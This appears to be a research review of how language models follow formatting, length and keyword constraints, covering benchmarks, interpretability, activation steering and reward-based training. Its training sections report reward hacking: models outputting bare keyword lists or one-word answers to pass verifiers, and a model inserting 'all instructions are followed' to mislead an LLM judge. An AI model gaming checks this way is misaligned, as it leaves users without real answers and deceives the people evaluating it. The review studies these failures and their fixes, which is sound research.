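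So far the constraints have mostly applied to the whole response, but real prompts often set rules for its parts. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 606 prompts that asked for a particular output format, all from published software, and 67.8% had at least one nested requirement. An example from their benchmark asks for a JSON object with a headline and a list. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and the list must have three items of at most 15 words each.

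The benchmark has 600 prompts, divided equally among four depths of nesting. The table gives the share of responses that satisfied everything.

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
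| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

A single mistake in the outer structure of a response can count as many failures, because each verifier has to find the part it checks. If the JSON object is unreadable, the checks on the headline and everything else inside it fail too.

Such mistakes seem to account for much of GPT-5.5's decline. It satisfied 96.7% of exact word counts and 90.1% of exact character counts, though these figures apparently exclude cases where the surrounding structure was missing. Yet it satisfied only 59.8% of individual constraints in prompts with one level of nesting. With three levels, it satisfied 66.9% of individual constraints but less often satisfied every constraint in a prompt. Prompts with deeper nesting probably also contain more constraints, in which case the table reflects the effects of both.

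Weaker models also had trouble with the counts. DeepSeek-R1 met exact word counts 37.0% of the time and exact character counts 28.5% of the time. Gemma's results may understate what it can do, because Mao and Chen ran it in a compressed form that fits on one graphics card.

### Hundreds of keywords

Researchers can test far longer lists when the constraints are simple. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark that requires a text to include between 10 and 500 given words. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a certain number of words and then fell more sharply. This looks more like a threshold than the smooth decline in Vasileva's averages.

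Required words are among the constraints that held up best in her tests, so IFScale is weak evidence of how models would handle hundreds of counts or formats. Even with keywords, a model must be extremely reliable to include every one. If it included each word with 99% probability, independently of the others, only 0.7% of its texts would contain all 500. At 99.9% per word, 61% would.

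## Do models keep track of constraints by themselves, and what helps them?

In NRETM, a program supplies the running record that a rule such as "exactly 15 words" requires. Today's assistants usually have no such program, so any record has to form inside the network, in its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token. Researchers can look for a record in the activations, and they can change the activations while the model runs to test whether the model uses the record.

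### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed evidence of an internal count comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, continues text with a fixed line width. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters. The prompt did not include the width, but by the third line Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

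To decide when to end a line, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width, and the length of the next word. In one example, the width is 50, the line so far has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word takes up ten characters, but only eight remain, so the line has to end.

The researchers first looked for the character count with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe on one of the model's first layers accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. As the count grows, the activations follow a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than a straight line. This keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring very large activations for high counts.

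The count comes from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. Several heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct the result if the recent tokens were longer or shorter than average. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the difference is small. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, so together they can distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone could not do. Later layers combine the number of remaining characters with the length of the planned next word.

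A successful probe shows only that the count can be read from the activations, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. When they erased the six-dimensional part that holds the count, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In a second experiment, they replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

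new activation = old activation − μ<sub>true count</sub> + μ<sub>other count</sub>

This changed whether the model broke the line even though the input text was the same, so the count is one cause of the line break.

Inserted characters can also disrupt the mechanism. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model failed to predict a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs were mostly common in code.

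Haiku's "characters remaining" plays the same role as the countdown in an NRETM flag, but the network calculates it, and only approximately. Training also rewards this skill constantly, because so many documents have fixed line widths. Even a model with 70 million parameters learns it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned to break lines. Erasing the part of the activations that would later hold the count had no effect early in training, but had a growing effect as the counting structure formed. The line-break result shows that transformers can keep a count, but they may not keep one for every rule a user states. A model may have had far less practice at writing sentences of exactly 15 words, for example.

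### Planning a rhyme

Some constraints require a model to prepare for a word it has not reached. Researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations linked to "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. The intervention worked only at the line break. The plan also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

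GPT-4 often lacked this kind of preparation in 2023, when it ended a sentence with a required word only about half the time. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan ahead.

### Does a model record which requirements it has met?

Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, tested whether models keep track of explicit constraints. They asked models with about 7 billion parameters to write a sentence with up to five keywords, then trained a probe to predict how many keywords the sentence had covered after each token. In one example, with the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", the correct count starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the model writes "sat", 2 at "chair", 3 at "shaved" and 4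 at "head".

The probe's predictions correlated with the true number at 0.85 to 0.90, with an average error of 0.5 to 0.7 keywords. Chen and Wan conclude that models may keep track of how many constraints they have completed.

That conclusion needs more support. The number of covered keywords can only rise as a sentence grows, so a probe that detected only the position in the sentence would also do fairly well. Chen and Wan did not test whether changing the signal changes the output. The total also doesn't identify the missing word. The model needs that information next, and the flags in Mention Flags and NRETM supply it.

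The models that followed the rule best did not have a stronger signal. The signal was strongest in Falcon-7B, with a correlation of 0.898, but Falcon included every keyword in only 55.3% of its sentences. Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.859 and included every keyword in 82.2% of its sentences.

Their tests of word counts show a similar gap between having information and acting on it. When asked for a sentence with an exact number of words, Llama 2 13B succeeded 6.1% of the time and missed by about seven words on average. When asked afterwards to count the words in its own sentences, its answers had a correlation of 0.9975 with the true counts. This doesn't prove that its counts were exact, since a model that always counted one word too many would also have a high correlation. But errors of seven words are hard to blame on poor counting if the model can count a finished sentence this well,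 so it seems unable to use the count while writing. Other models, such as Vicuna 7B, were poor at both tasks.

### Attention to the rule

Chen and Wan suspected that models give too little weight to the keywords. They estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the next one and found that text the model had already written contributed much more than the instruction or the keywords. This alone is weak evidence for their suspicion, because each word in a grammatical sentence depends heavily on the words before it.

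An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied the attention scores of the keywords by 1 + λ, where λ sets how much extra emphasis they receive. The share of sentences with every keyword rose from 82.2% to 88.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 80.4% to 89.0% for Mistral 7B, with little change in fluency. (By the published formula, the emphasis would lower a keyword's weight wherever its original score was negative, so adding a constant might work more consistently.)

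This method does not track progress, since it emphasizes a keyword as much after the model has used it as before. The improvement therefore suggests that the model omitted some keywords because the instruction had too little influence, not because the model failed to track which ones it had already used.

### Predicting failure before the first word

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the model's representation of the input that predicts whether its response will comply. This direction is a weighted combination of activations, so each prompt's position along it is a single number.

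According to Apple's summary of *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?*, moving representations along this direction raised compliance more than random changes did, without lowering response quality. The direction therefore has some causal effect on compliance. But it is found in the representation of the input, before the model has written anything, so it can't be a record of progress.

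A model that could warn users when it is likely to break a rule would be useful. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo and colleagues, 2025), finds that existing methods do not estimate this risk well, particularly when the errors are subtle. Using the model's internal states improves the estimates somewhat, but they remain inadequate in more complex cases. When a program can check the rule directly, for example by counting words, that is still a better check.

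### Steering a model towards a rule

Researchers can also try to insert a rule directly into a model's activations. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction, such as a request for facts about a footballer with and without "ensuring the output is valid JSON". They averaged the differences in activations at the last prompt token and scaled the average to length one, which gave them a direction u that represents the instruction.

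For rules about format, they then changed the activation x at every token to

x + (z − x · u) u

where z is the average position along u of prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 8 and the current token is at 3, the program adds 5 units of u. The token then looks, in this one respect, as if the instruction were in the prompt.

They tested four small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on format rules from IFEval:

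| Instruction in the prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| No | About 10% | About 30% |
| Yes | 60% to 90% | Noticeably higher in two of the four models |

The prompt contained no rule, so the rise from 10% to 30% shows that the directions influence the output. The second row shows that a plain written instruction in the prompt works much better than steering the activations. Steering lowered response quality about as much as the written instruction did, but in a few cases it produced nonsense or repetition.

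To control length, the researchers varied the strength of a single direction for brevity. Phi-3 Mini, one of the models, wrote a film plot of 324 words at strength 0, 81 words at 20 and 23 words at 40. When the prompt set a limit of one to five sentences, a strength of 20 made the model keep to the limit more often. The direction makes text shorter in general but contains no record of how many sentences the model has written.

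Stolfo and colleagues built steering directions from instructions not to use a certain word and found that these made the word more likely, presumably because the instruction mentions it. They made the word less likely by building a direction for including it and subtracting that direction. Steering also did little to enforce a rule that the response must end with a given sentence. The required sentence differed from prompt to prompt, so the average direction probably didn't capture any particular one.

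A larger and more recent test confirms that steering is a poor replacement for an instruction. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from 1,014 questions with and without a rule, then applied them to 1,014 new questions whose prompts did not mention the rule. The five rules were to write in lower case, write a single sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!". All three models tested followed the rules more often when they were written in the prompt than with any of the steering methods.

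One likely reason is that most of these methods add the same direction throughout the response. That suits a rule such as "use no commas", which always applies. But the model has to produce a fixed ending at one particular point, and a constant direction gives it no information about when it has reached that point.

### Writing the count into the text

A user who can't change a model's activations can still give it a record, by asking it to write one. For a sentence of exactly five words, the prompt can require a countdown marker before each word:

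> [5] The [4] old [3] dog [2] slept [1] soundly [0]

A program then deletes the markers. Each marker becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model only has to subtract one from the last number instead of recounting the sentence, and number sequences are very common in training texts. Position labels work the same way but count up, so the model has to compare each label with the target, whereas a countdown always ends at zero.

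The markers contain the same information as the length part of an NRETM flag, but the model calculates the number itself and reads it back as ordinary text. This method needs no training and works with a hosted decoder-only model, but the record can be wrong. The model might skip a number or put two words after one marker, and the countdown would still end at zero. Markers also make the raw output much longer. They provide only the count, so the model still has to choose words that end the sentence naturally at the right point, as it does with NRETM.

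### Counting a paraphrase as a mention

All the external trackers so far need an exact test for whether the text satisfies a constraint. In *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*, Mo, Fetahu and colleagues (2024) wanted a tracker that also accepts paraphrases. Their model, based on T5, turns a customer's question and a yes-or-no answer into a statement that makes sense on its own. The statement has to keep the content of both but need not use their exact words.

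Soft mention flags use the same three values as Mention Flags and enter the network through cross-attention in the same way, but they change from 1 to 2 under different conditions. After each token, a program takes the most recent words of the output, up to the length of the required phrase. It compares their meaning with the phrase's by turning both into vectors and measuring the similarity. The flag changes if the similarity is above one threshold and has risen by more than a second threshold since the previous token.

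In their example, the required phrase is "has full touchscreen function", and the output develops as follows:

| Latest token | Dell | Laptop | comes | with | full | touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The word "function" never appears, so an exact tracker would have left the phrase unfinished.

Mo and colleagues report that the method did better than existing ones on three datasets, in both automatic and human evaluations. But the test for a match has weaknesses. A paraphrase that builds up evenly over several words might never produce a large enough jump in similarity, even if it ends just as close in meaning. Similarity may also be high for phrases that differ only in a "not", which matters when the task is to report whether the answer was yes or no. Wrongly marking such a phrase as done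 would then make the model less likely to correct the mistake.

### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning before answering lets a model draft a sentence, number its words and revise it, but the effects on compliance are mixed. Two 2025 studies, *When Thinking Fails* and the paper that introduced the MathIF benchmark, found that step-by-step reasoning was often associated with lower compliance. In the 2026 ComplexIF results, turning reasoning on raised compliance considerably.

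The tasks differ in how much a draft can help. *When Thinking Fails* used IFEval among other prompts, and many of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, need no plan. MathIF attaches its rules to mathematics problems, so most of the reasoning is about the solution rather than the rules. ComplexIF includes rules that are very hard to satisfy without preparation, such as starting 26 sentences with the letters of the alphabet in order.

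Reasoning also puts a long stretch of text between the rule and the answer. Chen and Wan's measurements suggest this could make the rule harder to follow, since the models they examined drew much more on what they had already written than on the instruction. Reasoning that restates the rule and checks a draft against it reinforces the rule, but if the reasoning only works on the problem, the rule becomes a small and distant part of the input.

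The models differ as well. Those in ComplexIF had learned to reason during training, while some of the earlier comparisons used ordinary models that were told to think step by step. Vasileva likewise told ordinary models to plan, which made no difference. Because both the tasks and the models changed between studies, we can't tell which mattered more. One could find out by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, with simple and demanding rules attached to the same tasks.

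### Lost progress, neglect and inability

The kind of help that gets a model to follow a rule can show why it broke the rule before. If a correct running record raises compliance, the model had probably lost track of its progress. This explanation best fits failures to meet an exact sentence length, since T5 usually missed the required lengths until NRETM supplied the countdown. Llama 2 can count a sentence's length afterwards, which also suggests that the difficulty is keeping track while writing.

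If emphasizing a rule more is enough to get a model to follow it, neglect is the more likely explanation for the earlier failure. Neglect at least partly explains missing keywords, since the models could write the words and had them in the prompt, and stronger attention to them closed more than a third of the gap to full compliance. Old habits can have the same effect as low attention. For example, a small Llama model kept writing headings with colons after being told not to.

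Some failures remain when the record is correct and the rule is prominent. For example, NRETM had trouble with stop words even though the program's count was correct, so a better tracker would not have helped. The network would have needed training to learn which words the count referred to.

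## Does training on checkable constraints teach models to follow rules?

If a program can check whether a text obeys a rule, developers can also use its results to train the model that wrote the text. NRETM learned from stories that already satisfied their rules, and it still needed its programs when generating text. Training on a program's results doesn't require such stories, and the trained model writes without the program.

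### One training update

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, verifiers check each one, and the results become a number called the reward. The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, answer i has the weight

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

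A positive weight raises the probability of every token in the answer, including those unrelated to the rule, because the verifier checks only the finished text. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting version.

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the harbour in winter. Mention snow and use no commas." The model writes four answers, and the reward is either the share of constraints met or 1 for meeting both:

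| Answer | Constraints met | Reward by share | Weight | Reward only for all | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the harbour and the boats lie still. | Both | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Snow covers the harbour, and the boats lie still. | Snow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The boats lie still in the cold. | No commas | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The harbour is cold, grey and still. | Neither | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

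Both rewards are highest for the first answer, but the stricter one gives the two half-successes zero, the same as the complete failure. If the model had not happened to write the first answer, every strict reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. This is common with long lists of constraints. If a model satisfies all of them 1% of the time, a set of 16 answers will contain no success 85% of the time.

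Rewarding each constraint separately avoids this problem, but it also pays the model for meeting the easy constraints and leaving the hard one. He and colleagues compared the two on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, using expert-style rubrics. The strict reward led to a score of 58.1% on AdvancedIF and the fractional one to 53.6%. AdvancedIF itself counts only complete successes, which favours the strict reward. Even so, the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier messages, at 64.4% against 56.4%. (For an even mix of the two rewards, the paper gives an average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.)

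### Constraints kept out of training

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models with high IFEval scores had mostly practised its 25 constraint types. They wrote 58 new types for a test, IFBench, and 29 others for a training set, IFTrain. IFBench attaches one or two constraints to each of 300 real user requests. For example, one constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Most leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

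The researchers then trained several models on the IFTrain and IFEval types, adding up a reward for each constraint met. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types included in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (types kept out of training) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| – constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
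| – constraints on format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| – constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| – counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (ordinary requests, scored by an LLM judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Much of the training carried over to the new constraint types, though the trained model still failed more than half of IFBench and improved little at counting. The new types were also partly familiar, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to cover basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting, which many IFBench constraints also require.

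Variety in training helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though neither test has more than three per prompt. The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that range. Training on a range wider than the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range. Unlike NRETM, these models have no program to compare the numbers, so they have to learn to do it.

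Researchers can instead use the same verifiers to pair an answer that satisfies every constraint with one that doesn't. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains a model to prefer the first answer. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but on IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3. Most of GRPO's advantage in this comparison was therefore on familiar constraint types.

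### Passing the checks without doing the task

The fall on AlpacaEval points to a weakness in the reward. Suppose a user asks how to water a cactus and wants the answer to include "ladder", "violin" and "moon". A model could give sensible advice and then add "Ladder violin moon." The verifier would accept that answer, but it would also accept the meaningless last line alone, for the same reward.

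Pyatkin and colleagues report a case in which the prompt gave a maths problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

This is an example of reward hacking, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines as behaviour that raises a stand-in reward but departs from the intended goal. Here, the goal is to answer the request and satisfy its constraints. In one example, a user wants definitions of four musical terms in a list, with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training on verifier rewards, the model defined the terms but left out the markers. After training, it passed the verifier's check by writing the markers and the four terms, without definitions.

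Yoon and colleagues studied five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on verifier rewards raised the average share of IFBench prompts satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9%, but response quality fell in all five configurations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request, and the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality was also lower after reinforcement learning in all three pairs of published OLMo 3 models the researchers examined, although those models had trained on other tasks as well.

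The judge rates each response against the request without the constraint, so an awkward constraint can lower the rating of even the best answer that satisfies it. That may explain part of the 2.05-point average fall on prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterwards. It explains the 1.26-point fall on prompts they had already passed less well, because the models had satisfied those constraints with better answers before training.

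Word constraints had the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality, and the answers became much shorter. A limit on repeating words is easy to meet in a very short answer. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered "config". Many of the answers that raised the score on IFBench's word constraints from 7.0 to 48.1 may therefore be of little use.

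Large commercial models can produce such answers too. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the verifier but scored 2.00.

### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. An answer that earned some verifier reward gained a further point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The trained model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5, but only 30 on IFBench, where it improved less than a quarter as much as it did with verifier rewards alone.

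CALIF, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, needs no additional model. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The verifier covers the first term, whether the answer satisfies the constraints. The reward omits the second term, how probable the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. CALIF estimates this term with ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to the answer when given only the request. A bare list of keywords has a very low ℓ.

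Simply rewarding a high ℓ gives the model another shortcut in place of the first, which is to repeat phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards ℓ values within a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The ℓ values of these two answers, ℓ<sub>0</sub> and ℓ<sub>1</sub>, become the lower and upper limits.

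| New answer's ℓ | Reward | Invented example with ℓ<sub>0</sub> = −1.6 and ℓ<sub>1</sub> = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ<sub>0</sub> | Verifier reward only | A passing keyword list at −5.0 gets 1 |
| Between the limits | Verifier reward plus 0.1, if it met any constraint | A passing explanation at −1.3 gets 1.1 |
| Above ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 0 | A passing but repetitive text at −0.6 gets 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If two keyword lists and two explanations all pass, each list gets a reward of 1 and a weight of −1, and each explanation gets a reward of 1.1 and a weight of +1.

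Across the five configurations, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts satisfied from 27.0% to 34.6%, about 43% of the gain from verifier rewards alone, and left the quality rating almost unchanged at 4.59. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left compliance at 23.0%, barely above the initial 22.2%, while CALIF reached 28.8%.

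The method assumes that the starting model already answers requests well. A fluent but mistaken answer can fall between the limits and earn the bonus.

### Making the task part of the reward

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the content of the task into constraints. Each main prompt asks for a document with a given outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for instance, the section on history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the championships began. Programs check the language and how often "tournament" appears, and an LLM judge checks the explanation. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%, so a section that only repeats "tournament" gets a low score.

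The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either IFTrain or their own set, LIFT-Train. The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench (combined and conditional instructions) | −0.8 | +0.3 |

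During training on IFTrain, the median length of answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 when training continued to step 390. By then, 38% of the answers had high rewards and fewer than 30 words. In one example, the model received the full reward for answering only "China" when told to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution without using any word more than four times.

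No such answers appeared with LIFT-Train. This is partly because its prompts ask for long documents, but answers also did not shrink with a version that has no outlines and is much closer to IFTrain in form. Scoring the content therefore seems to prevent the collapse.

It did not produce a broad ability to follow rules, however, since LIFT-Train added about one point or less outside its own benchmark. Even the gain of 39.9 points needs some caution. Training and test share a task generator, a scoring formula and a lenient judge. In a comparison with human labels, the judge accepted 45 of 78 violating passages, so the model may have learned partly what the judge lets through. (Shown the whole document instead of the relevant passage, the same judge accepted 68 of the 78.)

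LIFT-Bench also suggests that constraints are easier to satisfy when each has its own section. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on prompts with outlines but 0.71 on prompts whose constraints applied to the whole response, even though the whole-response prompts had far fewer constraints. Some of the whole-response constraints may conflict, because the program that generates the prompts does not check a task's constraints against one another.

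### Rewards from rubrics and checklists

Models can be trained on rules that no program can check by using an LLM judge. He et al. trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write a rubric for each training prompt and another to judge answers against it. Training on these judgements raised a third copy's AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on system prompts. On MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The score on IFEval, already 89.9%, hardly changed.

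A judge's errors do more harm in training than in measurement, because training makes answers that exploit them more likely. In early runs, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. He and colleagues responded by training the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and similar clutter and one against answers that stop partway. They report that this solved the problem, but such criteria can only target tricks that someone has noticed.

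*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method that needs no human labels. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads several answers of varying quality to a request and turns the ways they could fail into a checklist. It then scores new answers on every item, with help from a program when the item can be checked exactly. A smaller model then learns from the resulting pairs of better and worse answers through DPO.

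Training a small model on a large model's checklist-based judgments raised the share of its FollowBench responses that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, and the share of InFoBench requirements it met from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same large model judged without a checklist, the small model did slightly worse on both than before training, at 70.3% and 76.1%, so the checklist accounts for the improvement. Scoring took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

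Here, too, the model sometimes took a shortcut, writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer, until the researchers added a general requirement to address the request directly. Programs and judges can also correct each other's scoring errors. One response to a translation request was a garble of several languages. The program gave it full marks for being in Spanish, but the checklist judge gave it zero.

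*VerIF* (2025) tested how much two kinds of check, programs and a judge, each contribute to training. With both, the trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, a set of Chinese prompts with checklists. Without the judge, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%. Without the programs, IFEval fell to 76.2% but CFBench rose to 73.0%. The programs mainly helped with constraints on form, while the judge improved scores on both benchmarks.

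### A general ability or practice?

There is good evidence that models learn more than the exact constraints they practise. The training set for *VerIF* has only five broad constraint types, but training on it improved compliance with most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five. Pyatkin and colleagues left whole categories of constraints out of training. Leaving out capital letters or format barely changed IFEval scores, but leaving out length or keywords lowered them considerably more, so some skills need direct practice.

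Requirements about meaning are a harder test of training on checkable constraints, and the results depended on the training method. Yoon and colleagues trained models on 95,373 prompts with IFTrain and IFEval constraints, then tested them on AdvancedIF's single-message prompts. Averaged over the five configurations, the share of responses that met every criterion was 28.3% before training, 27.6% after training on verifier rewards alone, and 31.8% after CALIF. Across three rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and verifier rewards alone did so in 14.

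The prompts and constraints were the same under both rewards, so the poor results from verifier rewards alone do not rule out that checkable constraints teach something of wider use. Much of the benefit was probably lost because the models also learned to neglect the request. The average gain on AdvancedIF was only 3.5 points even with the better reward, and no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

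For the largest models, outside researchers usually can't tell general ability from practice, because developers rarely publish their training prompts. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, is 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. Models may have improved at unfamiliar constraints since 2025, but developers could also have trained on IFBench's 58 constraint types, which have been public since then. The leaderboard measures only whether answers satisfy the constraints, so a reply like DeepSeek's five numbers would count as a success.

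## Can models apply rules that have conditions and exceptions?

Most of the constraints discussed so far, such as a ban on commas, apply to every response. But a refund policy or a tax code consists mainly of rules that apply only in certain cases, and some of its rules make exceptions to others. A model has to notice which rules apply to the case, choose between similar ones, work out which exceptions hold and carry out the result, often with some arithmetic.

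### One fee and several ways to get it wrong

Suppose an airline has three rules (invented for this example):

- Each checked bag costs €40.
- A bag over 23 kg costs €100 extra, or €200 extra if it weighs over 32 kg.
- Gold members do not pay the €40 for one of their bags.

A gold member checks two bags, which weigh 20 kg and 26 kg. She owes €40 for one bag and €100 for the extra weight, or €140 in total.

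| Error | Example | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a rule | No charge for the extra weight | €40 |
| Confusing similar rules | The surcharge for bags over 32 kg | €240 |
| Misapplying an exception | Neither bag costs €40 | €100 |
| Miscalculating | 40 + 100 = 150 | €150 |

Errors can also cancel out. A model that fails to apply the exemption and omits the charge for one of the bags still gets €140, so a correct total doesn't prove that the model applied the rules correctly.

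### Picking the right rule and carrying it out

*Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides such failures into triggering errors, in which the model picks a rule that does not fit the case, and execution errors, in which it picks the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion. The paper's benchmark, RuleBench, adapts six existing datasets on family relationships, harmful content, common sense, science, mathematics and Chinese criminal cases. Exactly one if-then rule fits each question, so RuleBench does not test exceptions or combinations of rules.

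In one question, the model had to work out how Susan is related to Jennifer. It chose the right rule, a long chain of fathers, sons, brothers and sisters, but followed the chain only as far as Susan's brother Paul and then concluded that Paul was Jennifer's daughter-in-law.

The researchers varied how many irrelevant rules accompanied the right one. The table shows accuracy at sorting harmful texts into six categories:

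| Model | No rules | Right rule only | With 2 irrelevant rules | With 30 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.1% | 99.7% | 88.9% | 72.6% |

Models need little skill to get their scores when given only the right rule. ChatGPT wrote each rule from the text and its correct category, and the rule names that category, so a model can copy it. The decline in scores as rules are added is a better measure of how well models choose among them. On family relationships, where the conditions are much longer, even GPT-4o scored 62.7% with two irrelevant rules and 59.0% with thirty.

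Models usually did better with rules written in ordinary language than with the same rules written as logical formulas. With thirty irrelevant rules, GPT-4o scored 59.0% on family relationships for ordinary language and 43.1% for formulas, though the gap for GPT-4 Turbo was only about two points. ChatGPT translated some of the rules into formulas, so mistranslations may account for part of the difference on other tasks.

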